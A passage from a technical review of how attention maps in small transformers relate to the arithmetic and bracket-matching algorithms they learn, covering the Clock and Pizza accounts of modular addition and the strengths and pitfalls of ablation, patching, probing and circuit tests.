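A one-layer version of the model also formed staircase patterns in its attention maps, but it didn't learn to add perfectly. Kruthoff found no sign in its vectors that it separated questions by whether a digit needed a carry.

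In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) separated reading from calculating even more completely. Their network adds numbers modulo 59, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The question may contain variables assigned earlier in the text. For example, if b = 17, then b + 19 gives 36. The network has two layers with one head each, and only the second layer has an MLP. The training data left out about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible number pairs.

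In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, and the "=" row attends to the two operands in the sum. If an operand is a variable, the "=" row then holds its name. In the second layer, the "=" row uses that name to attend to the assigned number, so it has bright cells at the two numbers to be added, wherever they appear in the text.

Three tests support the view that the addition happens after attention. The vector entering the MLP points in almost the same direction as the sum of the value-output map's outputs for the two numbers. Linear probes could predict the network's answer from the vectors after the MLP but not from those before it. Exoo and colleagues then removed attention, passed every pair of numbers through the second layer's value-output map, added the two results and gave the sum to the MLP. This reduced network was right on all but two of the 3,481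 pairs (99.94 per cent).

Like the sum of two digit vectors in Bai and colleagues' network, the MLP's input still contains the operands as separate terms. Each neuron that Exoo and colleagues describe receives one wave that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. In the construction they use for their theory, the neurons square this total. With x and y as the two angles, which are proportional to the numbers, the square contains the term

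$$2\cos x \cos y = \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$$

The first part depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The waves repeat every 59 steps, so sums that differ by 59 give the same value. Other neurons use waves of other frequencies, and together they single out the right answer.

Exoo and colleagues analysed the mechanism in detail in only one trained network, although they report the same attention behaviour across training runs. Ordinary addition with carries may not work the same way. But the network is a counterexample to treating each head as one subtask. When both operands are variables, a single head looks up both values at once, and no head performs the addition.

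## Can one attention pattern fit several algorithms?

Two networks can read the same digits and process them differently. The best-studied example is addition modulo 59, which Exoo and colleagues' network performs. Researchers have described two algorithms for it that each start by reading both operands, but they now disagree about whether trained networks really use two. Conversely, work on matching brackets describes networks that solve the same task equally well but have very different attention maps.

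### Adding angles and adding vectors

Both algorithms represent numbers as points on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. If the number n is the point at an angle of n × 30°, then 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. A network that has only the coordinates needs two formulas to do this:

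$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

The first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the coordinates of the point at 30°. Every term multiplies a coordinate of one operand by a coordinate of the other, so a network can't compute these coordinates by addition alone.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two vectors, which takes only addition. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.067), a point inside the circle in the direction of 15°. In general,

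$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos x+\cos y,\ \sin x+\sin y\right) = \cos\tfrac{x-y}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{x+y}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

The averages of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre:

| Pair with sum 1 | Average | Direction | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | (0.933, 0.25) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | (−0.683, −0.183) | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | (0.25, 0.067) | 15° | 0.26 |

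Doubling the direction gives 30° in each case, because 390° is the same as 30°. An MLP can approximate this doubling with absolute values. If the average is (u, v), then |u| − |v| is close to the cosine of the doubled angle and (|u + v| − |u − v|)/√2 is close to its sine, both multiplied by the average's distance from the centre. For 10 + 3, these come to 0.183 and 0.095, which give an angle of about 27°. This is closer to 30°, the angle for the number 1, than to the angle for any other number.

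This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't share. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both average to the centre of the circle, so the network can't use the average to distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

### Turning attention up and down

To find out which algorithm networks learn, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks with four heads to add modulo 59. The input consists of just two tokens, a and b, and the answer comes from the position of b. There is no causal mask. They mixed each head's learned attention map A with a map J that gives every position the same weight:

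$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha) J$$

At an attention rate α of 1, attention works normally. At 0, every head gives both operands equal weight on every question.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One is gradient symmetricity, which is high if a small change to the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the vector for b. It is high for the Pizza algorithm because the scores depend only on the sum of the two vectors. In the Clock algorithm, the two changes generally have different effects because coordinates of one vector are multiplied by coordinates of the other, so the effect of changing a coordinate depends on what it is multiplied by.

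Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the network's score for the correct answer among questions with the same operand difference a − b, divided by the spread of that score over all questions. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score. The Pizza algorithm should have a low value because numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to a point near the centre, which produces weak scores.

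| | Uniform attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports a test in which all but one circle was removed from the number vectors of the network with uniform attention. The network then got 32.8 per cent of questions right, and none right when the operands differed by certain amounts. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the remaining scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

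In networks with a residual-stream width of 128, raising the attention rate switched the algorithm fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a network with fully learned attention that counted as Pizza on both measures (0.995 and 0.156). So by their criteria, ordinary attention is compatible with either algorithm.

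Uniform attention is more informative, because heads with fixed weights can only add what they copy. A head can contribute products only if its weights change with the numbers. Suppose a head copies cos x from operand a with weight 0.5 + 0.1 cos y, where x and y are the angles of a and b. Its output contains 0.1 cos x cos y, one of the products the Clock needs. The weight varies between 0.4 and 0.6 on single questions, but averages 0.5 over all values of b. A map averaged over questions, like the ones Bai and colleagues used for multiplication, would look the same for this head as for one that always weights both operands equally.

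### Are these really two algorithms?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

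A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues' uniform-attention network had three main circles, on which each number is 17, 3 or 44 steps of 1/59 of a turn further round than the number before it. On the first circle, an answer that is too high by 7 lands right next to the correct one, since 17 × 7 = 119 is two full turns plus one step. The other circles tell them apart. If each circle contributes the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the correct answer, the scores are:

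| Candidate | 17-step circle | 3-step circle | 44-step circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Too high by 7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Too high by 20 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |

In support of this account, McCracken and colleagues fitted each neuron in the first MLP layer with the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b. Across a wide range of training settings, the networks usually remained accurate when these fitted sums replaced the real neurons, even in networks with learned attention. This result is good evidence against a strict Clock, in which the attention layer would already have multiplied the operands' coordinates. However, their claim is about an abstract template, and they allow that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the features the template requires.

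Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock and Pizza circuits are essentially the same. They examined the values entering the MLP's neurons, grouped by circle. In a Clock, pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle, while in a Pizza they should be spread along a line, so that all the pairs together fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network and in most of the networks they trained themselves, with either kind of attention.

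Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the Clock can't occur under certain assumptions. One assumption, that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, already excludes products, so the case against the Clock depends on the measurements. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also had a component that depends jointly on both numbers, which they interpret as attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer.

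Their own comparison using Zhong and colleagues' measures also found a difference that needs explaining. They compared distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Between networks with uniform and learned attention, it was 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. The largest value between any two of their four architectures was 1.35. Neither measure always identified which kind of attention a network had, but learned attention evidently changes how the scores respond to the operands. The evidence for a shared first step of adding vectors is stronger than the evidence for complete equivalence.

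If the 2025 papers are right, networks with uniform and learned attention use the same algorithm, even though their attention maps look different. Someone comparing the maps question by question would find fixed weights in one network and varying weights in the other, and might wrongly infer two mechanisms. If Zhong and colleagues are right, networks that all "attend to both operands" use different algorithms. In either case, the description "attends to both operands" is too coarse to identify the algorithm.

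The maps also don't show what these networks compute in parallel. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of a related network that has no attention and adds the number vectors directly. Most of its neurons contributed to only one circle, so the network processed the circles in parallel, with little interference, before the final layer combined them. This is parallel subcomputation in a strong sense, without any attention map. In the networks with attention heads, the map has only two columns regardless of how many circles the MLP uses.

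### Matching brackets with equal weights

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, ([]) is correct, but ([)] is not. After ([], the next closing bracket must be round. A programmer would work this out by keeping a list of the open brackets, called a stack, and an attention head that worked the same way would attend to the last bracket not yet closed. Earlier researchers had found heads that do this.

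A network can also solve the task with equal attention weights everywhere. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its type and nesting depth. The second layer's value-output map then writes a vector for each opening bracket and the negative of that vector for the bracket that closes it. In ([], the two square brackets cancel, leaving only the vector for the open round bracket, from which the MLP can compute the answer. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate correctly nested strings of any length, and networks they trained with uniform attention were more than 99 per cent accurate.

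So a map of equal weights can appear in one network that does modular addition and in another that matches brackets, just as nearly the same map appeared in Cabannes and colleagues' networks for copying and parity.

These networks were forced to use uniform attention, so Wen and colleagues also looked at what ordinary training produces. They trained networks with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two networks' maps of the same string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps.

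The variation depends on how much freedom the rest of the network has. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to a specific code for type and depth, the difference between maps fell to 0.24. They also proved that, if the first layer encodes only type and depth, a network that predicts as well as possible at every length must satisfy a balance condition, in which a matched pair of brackets has no net effect on later predictions. This condition constrains how strongly a head attends to the two brackets relative to what it copies from them, but many different maps can satisfy it. Networks that violated the condition less tended to do better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

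Inspecting a single weight matrix doesn't identify the algorithm either. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share any chosen matrix. Their proof obtains both transformers by deleting weights from a much larger random network, so it shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them.

### When the readable pattern has nothing to do with the task

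A map with a clear pattern can mislead too. Wen and colleagues' formal argument for this is their Proposition 1, which states that, whatever a transformer's query and key matrices are, one can choose the output layer so that the network produces zero for every input. The proof sets the output layer's weights to zero. It requires no assumption about how the network was trained, and the resulting network can't do anything useful. The proposition therefore shows that attention maps alone don't determine a network's output, but it leaves open whether a working network could have irrelevant maps.

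Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of brackets, so that the output at each position is the token already there. In a four-layer network with over 96 per cent accuracy, one layer attended to a particular type of bracket, another to closing brackets, and a third avoided one type. These patterns are easy to describe, but none explains copying. A one-layer network with over 90 per cent accuracy attended only to closing brackets. Networks can copy despite such patterns because the residual stream already carries each token forward.

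Every readable pattern was misleading in those two networks. In another four-layer network, some heads attended to closing brackets while others attended to the current position, which is a sensible way to copy. Wen and colleagues present these networks as examples and don't estimate how common each kind is.

Irrelevant attention is easy to find in a copying task because the network doesn't need to move anything between positions. Addition does require this, since the "=" position in 57+68= contains no digits and heads have to bring them there. At least some of the attention in a working addition network must therefore be relevant, but an individual head may still have a tidy pattern and contribute little.

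### The debate about text classifiers

Researchers in language processing had a similar debate in 2019, mostly about recurrent text classifiers. Such a network reads a text word by word, updating a vector at each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted sum of these vectors, which the network uses to classify the text, for example to decide whether a film review is positive.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the main contributions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found attention weights that were very different from the learned ones but gave the same predictions. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that attention weights correlated only weakly with importance as measured by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. Removing high-weight words often had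 little effect, while removing low-weight words was sometimes disastrous.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so attention weights changed after training aren't ones the network would have learned. Kadem and Zheng also credit them with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the network does. Staircase maps are highly plausible because they resemble addition as taught in school, but that resemblance is no evidence that they are faithful.

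Jain and Wallace's result applies only partly to arithmetic. If a film is described in a review as dull, slow and badly acted, a classifier can shift its attention between these criticisms and still classify the review correctly. In 57+68, no other digit can replace the 7. In a one-layer network, the vector at each position contains only information about its own token and place, so moving all the attention away from the 7 would generally lose information needed for the answer. Deeper arithmetic networks are more like recurrent ones, because the vector at one position can already contain information from others. For example, Bai and colleagues' multiplication network appears to collect several digits at one position, so different second-layer attention maps could provide the same information.

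Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to transformers as much as to recurrent networks, but it does little to weaken the evidence from modular addition and bracket matching, because those networks were trained with the attention they used. That evidence shows that equally successful networks can have different attention maps, but not that any one of them could do without its own map, since its other weights have adapted to it.

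Serrano and Smith's warning applies fully to arithmetic, since a digit with a small attention weight can decide the answer. But the warning is easier to act on in addition because anyone can work out which digits the answer depends on, whereas people can disagree about which words in a review should matter, and gradients are only one way of measuring it. A researcher can therefore compare the weights with the digits that matter in each question, though this doesn't show how the network uses those digits.

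## Which tests turn an attention map into evidence about a mechanism?

To find out how a network uses the digits it attends to, researchers change something inside it, or decode what its components write, and compare the result with a prediction. The main tests support different claims and mislead in different ways:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
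| Ablating a head | replaces its output with an average | the output matters for a type of question | the average may be a false signal, or another component may take over |
| Blocking a link | sets one attention weight to zero | information travels by that route | the lost weight moves to other positions |
| Patching an output or a path | inserts the output from another question | what the output tells later components | the mixture may never occur in normal use |
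| Decoding the value-output map | calculates what a head writes for each input | what the head copies | later components may ignore it |
| Probing | trains a simple model to read out a quantity | where and when the quantity is available | the network may not use it |
| Keeping only the proposed circuit | replaces everything else | the proposed parts are enough | the score depends on the replacement |

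Philip Quirke, Clement Neo and Fazl Barez used nearly all of these tests in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 small networks on addition, subtraction or both, with extra examples of long carries. Twenty-nine of them got fewer than 10 questions in a million wrong, measured separately for each operation in networks that do both.

### An algorithm to test

The algorithm they propose for addition sorts each column into one of three categories. The category is 0 if the two digits add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9. The network then combines the categories, starting from the left:

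$$\mathrm{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In effect, the network skips every column that adds up to 9 and uses the first remaining column to determine whether there is a carry, like the imagined head that handled 445 + 555.

An automated search for each subtask in each network treated every head or MLP at a particular position as a separate node. It kept the nodes that attended to the right digits at a suitable position and caused the expected damage when ablated. All 27 accurate networks that can add had a node for every required subtask; the other two accurate networks only subtract. The networks differed in which heads performed each subtask and how many shared it.

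The agreement is impressive, but the search kept only nodes that fitted the algorithm. The accurate addition networks use between 22 and 66 head nodes each, so a match could occur by chance. Running the same search for a wrong algorithm would show how likely that is.

### Ablating a head

Ablations of one-layer networks have shown that replacing a head's output with its average can push the MLP towards a confident wrong answer, which makes the head look more important than it is. In deeper networks, ablation can also make a head look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its removal.

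In GPT-2 small, three heads help to write "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such self-repair occurs across model sizes and families but is usually incomplete.

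Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single components in the intact network can fail to tell a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their solution is to remove the main heads S and measure how much more another head u matters afterwards:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S$$

This score ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based on the intact network.

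A network can recover from an ablation without having a spare copy of the ablated part. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the same task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name they attend to. Without the main heads, these two attend to the name less and so lower its score less.

A small ablation effect in a two-layer adder is weak evidence that the ablated head does nothing, because heads in the second layer can change their output when a first-layer head is removed. In a one-layer network, removing one head cannot change the output of another.

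### Blocking a link

To test whether a row needs information from a certain position, a researcher can block the link by masking its attention score, just as the causal mask hides later positions. But the weights in the row must still add up to 1, so the lost weight goes to other positions, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes.

A head might put weight 0.5 on a 5 and 0.5 on a 6, and write 5.5. Blocking the 5 puts all the weight on the 6, so the head writes 6. It would write the same value for 6 + 6, so the network may confidently give the answer to that problem instead.

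Blocking other links as a control helps to detect such side effects. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured how much messages from other language models influenced a model's answer, then blocked attention to those messages. This removed 80 per cent of the influence in one model, but 117 and 132 per cent in two others, so it overshot. The control blocked attention to an equally long part of the model's own earlier response, which increased the measured influence by 14 per cent in one model and 20 per cent in another. The model with the 80 per cent reduction also has a recurrent state, which can carry information past the blocked links.

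Blocking is particularly useful for distinguishing direct routes from indirect ones. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) separately blocks the links from a recording to the text of a question, from the recording to the answer, and from the question to the answer. In Bai and colleagues' multiplication network, a researcher could block the first-layer link from a₁ to the position of b₂ in one run, and the second-layer link from that position to the answer row in another. If the attention tree is right, blocking either link should keep the product a₁b₁ from reaching the answer row. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the effect of blocking depends on which layers it covers.

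### Replacing the whole map

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, extended this approach and used attention maps well. The task is to follow a chain of references, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?" Muşat trained three 12-layer networks, each with one head per layer, on three-step chains.

Muşat used clear patterns in the maps to guess where each useful head needed to read, then replaced the maps with fixed weights. Each useful head got a weight of 1 on the expected position and 0 everywhere else. Each idle head got either equal weights or weights that made each position attend only to itself. With all the heads replaced at once, the error was below 0.05, compared with below 0.01 before the replacement and about 1 for a network that always guesses zero. Then removing a useful link raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89.

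The one exception in each network was the first useful head, which attends to the previous position. Giving it equal weights raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat attributes this to the head's role in enabling later heads to find the right position. The test had already fixed where those later heads attend, so the first head had little left to do. Tests with fixed maps will generally underrate heads that determine where other heads attend.

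This is strong evidence of what the heads read, because the network still worked when it could read little else. It is weaker evidence of what the network computes, since the value-output maps and MLPs stayed the same. The three networks also learned quite different circuits, each with four useful heads although three would have been enough, so even a well-tested map of one network doesn't show how others do the task.

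### Patching an output

Patching tests how the rest of the network uses a signal. Suppose a network is adding 238 + 415 = 653 and is about to write the tens digit, 5. The tens column gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the units carry 1. A researcher also runs the network on 264 + 415 = 679, where the units don't carry, and copies the output of the heads that supposedly deliver the carry into the first run, replacing those heads' original output. If these heads deliver only the carry, the network should now write 4. If it writes 7, they also deliver the tens-column sum from the second run.

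The control uses a question such as 269 + 415 = 684, in which the units do carry. Inserting those heads' output from this question should leave the 5 unchanged. Quirke, Neo and Barez ran their carry swaps, with matched controls, on four networks (two for addition and two for both operations). The digit flipped only when the deciding carry changed.

The controls show that not every disturbance changes the digit, but they don't show that the heads deliver a finished carry. If the heads delivered the units' sum and the MLP decided whether to carry, they would pass the same controls, because 13 and 14 both lead to a carry and 9 doesn't. Quirke, Neo and Barez also moved the MLP's carry input gradually from one value to the other, and the output changed abruptly. The MLP could behave this way whether it receives a finished carry or works out the carry from a sum.

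A head's output goes to every later component that reads the residual stream. To find out which of them use it, a researcher can patch a single path, changing what one component receives from the head and leaving everything else alone. In the addition networks, these tests showed that several heads deliver the carry to the MLP that produces the answer digit, and that no single head is necessary.

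Patching also traced the carry to nodes at the end of the question. The "=" position contains the carry too, which could suggest that the network computes it there, but Quirke, Neo and Barez describe "=" as a depot rather than the source. They are less sure of the source in networks with many digits, because the carry becomes harder to separate from other information.

### When patching creates a false effect

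Patching can create a vector that the network never produces itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with points within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Arithmetic networks often represent numbers as points on circles, so this problem applies to them. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but the patched vector can also activate a normally inactive pathway and seem to confirm a wrong hypothesis.

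*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analyses how patching one direction of a vector can change a network's output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, but a later component would write a carry if it became 1. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1), from a question with a carry into one without, changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The network now writes a carry, although it normally uses neither number to do so.

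Replacing the whole vector exposes the illusion, because the second number in (1, 0) is still 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced the margin between two answers by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole MLP gave −8 per cent. If patching part of a component seems to have a much larger effect than patching all of it, that is a warning sign of this illusion.

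### A bright position with little effect

Patching can also contradict an attention map. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained two-layer networks to predict whether an elliptic curve's rank is 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is a measure of how many rational solutions it has. The input is a list of 128 numbers calculated from the curve. The numbers at prime positions determine the rest, and 198 of the 200 first-layer heads in 50 networks attended more to prime positions than to the others.

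So the maps were right about which kind of position matters. In the network that Konda analysed most closely, they were a poor guide to which primes matter most. Konda replaced one position at a time with its counterpart from a curve of the other rank. An effect of 1 would mean that the network's output changed completely to that of the other curve:

| Position | Patching effect | Attention from one first-layer head |
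|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect, and position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention figures cover only one head, so other heads may attend to position 31. However, Konda says that positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across the layers.

The patching table is good evidence against ranking positions by brightness, but weaker evidence that 31 matters most. Konda found neurons whose weights closely follow the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula that weights the number at prime p in proportion to log p / p, which is 0.22 for 11 and 0.11 for 31. If the network computes this sum, changing the number at 11 by one should matter about twice as much as changing the number at 31 by one, so the patching results are as hard to reconcile with Konda's mechanism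 as with the map. The effects are also small, Konda gives no margins of error for them, and opposite changes can cancel in an average over 200 pairs of curves. Replacing the number at 11 also leaves those at 22 and 33 unchanged, although they depend on it, so the patched list may not belong to any curve.

### Decoding and probing

Decoding a value-output map shows what a head would write for each digit, which the attention map does not show. The head copies the digit's value if the ten results lie along a line in order, and its parity if they form two groups, odd and even. This decoding describes only the head itself. For a head in a later layer, the researcher also has to know what the vectors contain when they reach it.

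Quirke, Neo and Barez plotted the outputs of heads that supposedly sort columns into three categories, and the outputs formed a distinct cluster for each category. Only clear gaps between the clusters indicate that a head has done some sorting, because a head that merely added the digits would produce a line from 0 to 18, which would also show three separate stretches when coloured by category. For two nodes, the plots could show either two categories or three, and Quirke, Neo and Barez say that the algorithm would work with either after small changes.

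Probes can find a quantity wherever it is available in a simple form, which makes them useful for claims about order. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A probe on 20 neurons in Konda's network separated the two ranks with a score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network's own output weights scored only 0.956 on the same neurons.

Patching revealed a similar case in a five-digit addition network. To output the hundreds digit, the network needs the carry from the tens column. An earlier position already contains this carry, so a probe there would find it. But the answer row recomputes the carry from the two tens digits and uses the earlier result only when the two disagree.

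A failed probe is not conclusive either. Quirke, Neo and Barez describe an algorithm that finishes all the carries by the "=" position, but their probes found the resolved carry later, where the network reads it to produce an answer digit. The delay was two positions in networks for five and six digits, and three in networks for eight. The network may leave the carry unresolved until then, or it may store it earlier in a form that a simple probe can't read.

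### Keeping only the proposed circuit

As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablation mainly tests whether components are necessary, not whether they explain the whole behaviour. The reverse test keeps the proposed circuit and replaces everything else. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) measures the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{everything replaced}}{\text{intact} - \text{everything replaced}}$$

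where each term is a score for the correct answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the intact network. What the researcher leaves in place matters: that study replaced only MLP neurons from layer 16 on and kept all the attention heads, so its scores can't show which heads are needed.

Quirke, Neo and Barez kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit addition network:

| Nodes kept | The others replaced with | Share of accuracy retained |
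|---|---|---|
| The 48 in the proposed circuit | their averages | 0.94 |
| The 48 in the proposed circuit | values from other questions | 0.62 |
| 48 chosen at random | either | 0.00 |

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) draws on a strict standard under which a node is irrelevant only if any value it normally takes can replace it. The drop from 0.94 to 0.62 shows that some of the 104 discarded nodes are relevant by that standard. Redundancy could explain the drop, because a spare head outside the proposed circuit does little harm when it writes an average but may deliver the wrong carry when it holds a value from another question. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such scores can change substantially with the method of ablation, so a single score means little unless the method is also reported.

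The random sets are a weak control. If addition needed just ten particular nodes, a random selection of 48 would include all ten about once in 200,000 tries. We would therefore expect almost any selection that ignores how the network works to score 0.00.

The test was most useful where it failed. In a six-digit network that both adds and subtracts, the proposed circuit retained 0.89 of the accuracy on addition, but only about 0.5 on subtractions with a positive answer and 0.37 on those with a negative one. The search had missed a group of heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow, the counterpart of a carry in subtraction. Each head was redundant, so ablating one at a time did almost nothing. Together, their output contained the borrow in a form that Quirke, Neo and Barez could decode every time, and patching the whole group always flipped the answer digit, while matched controls never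 did. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. Adding nodes at random had little effect until there were about 80 of them. (These results come from one training run per network.)

A circuit can pass such tests without being very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for addition and five other tasks from language models with two to four billion parameters. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit when they used one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more when they used another. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined components.

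Li and Subramani's circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. Some of the overlap between tasks may also be real. When Quirke, Neo and Barez built an addition network into a larger one and trained it to subtract as well, 42 of the 48 inserted nodes were still used for addition, and 40 of them were used for subtraction with a positive answer. In such a network, a circuit for one operation would contain most of the circuit for the other.

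### What would establish parallelism

Two parts of a calculation are parallel if neither depends on the other's output and a researcher can change each one alone and get the effect that arithmetic predicts.

Components that run at the same time aren't necessarily separate subcomputations, because they may duplicate each other's work. Most of Konda's neurons that match the Mestre-Nagao sum compute roughly scaled copies of the same total, rather than sums over different primes. Similarly, changing only one of the heads that deliver the borrow does almost nothing, because the others deliver the same information.

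Cleanly removing one part of a computation also doesn't show that it runs in parallel with the rest. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a language model that is given sums whose answers are all 1 too high and continues the pattern, so that 3 + 3 gives 7. Ablating certain heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0 per cent and restored ordinary addition to 100 per cent. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values specific to each question gave the same result. So the extra 1 is separable from the sum, but the result would be the same whether the model found 6 first and then added 1, or prepared the 1 while still finding the 6.

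To test whether the heads depend on the sum, a researcher could change the sum inside the model from 6 to 8 and examine what the heads write. If they still write "add 1", they don't depend on it, but if their output changes from a signal for 7 to one for 9, they do. The final answer should change in either case, so the researcher also needs to measure the heads' output. The changed-remainder test checks for the same kind of dependence in written division, where the signal is text.

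Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so a researcher can show that they compute in parallel just by showing that each has its own effect. In the addition networks, different first-layer heads in an answer row supply the column's sum and information about the carry. The swaps show that the carry can be changed alone. The evidence for the column sum is mainly attention patterns and ablations, so a matching swap would supply the missing evidence.

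Sorting the columns is another good candidate for parallel work, because first-layer heads at different positions read different pairs of digits and can't use each other's results. Combining the categories has to come later, and the algorithm Quirke, Neo and Barez give for this in a five-digit network can't be quite right. In their algorithm, a first-layer head at "=" combines categories that first-layer nodes at earlier positions have worked out, but in a single forward pass a first-layer head can read only the original tokens. Either this head works directly from the digits, or the network combines the categories in the second layer, where the probes found the resolved carry. Checking such an algorithm means confirming that each node comes after its inputs in the layers as well as in the text.

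The answer digits are less independent than in the one-layer network. Ablating one first-layer head at the last digit of the question affected four of the six answer digits, all except the tens and units. The nodes at each position after the "=" sign contribute to only one digit, but nodes at or before the sign can compute information that several digits use.

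## Do large language models do arithmetic in parallel parts, and do their attention maps show it?

There is good evidence that large language models do arithmetic in parallel parts, at least for short sums, but little of it comes from attention maps. Two differences from the small networks affect what a map can show. The small networks learned only arithmetic, usually with one token per digit, while large language models learn arithmetic as they learn to predict all kinds of text, and many read several digits as a single token.

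### Fewer columns and more heads

Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* notes. Such a model reads 57+68= as four tokens (apart from a start marker) and produces the whole answer, 125, in one step. The "=" row of the map has one column per operand, so no staircase can form. The units and tens exist only inside the vectors. In this respect, the maps resemble those of the networks that add modulo 59.

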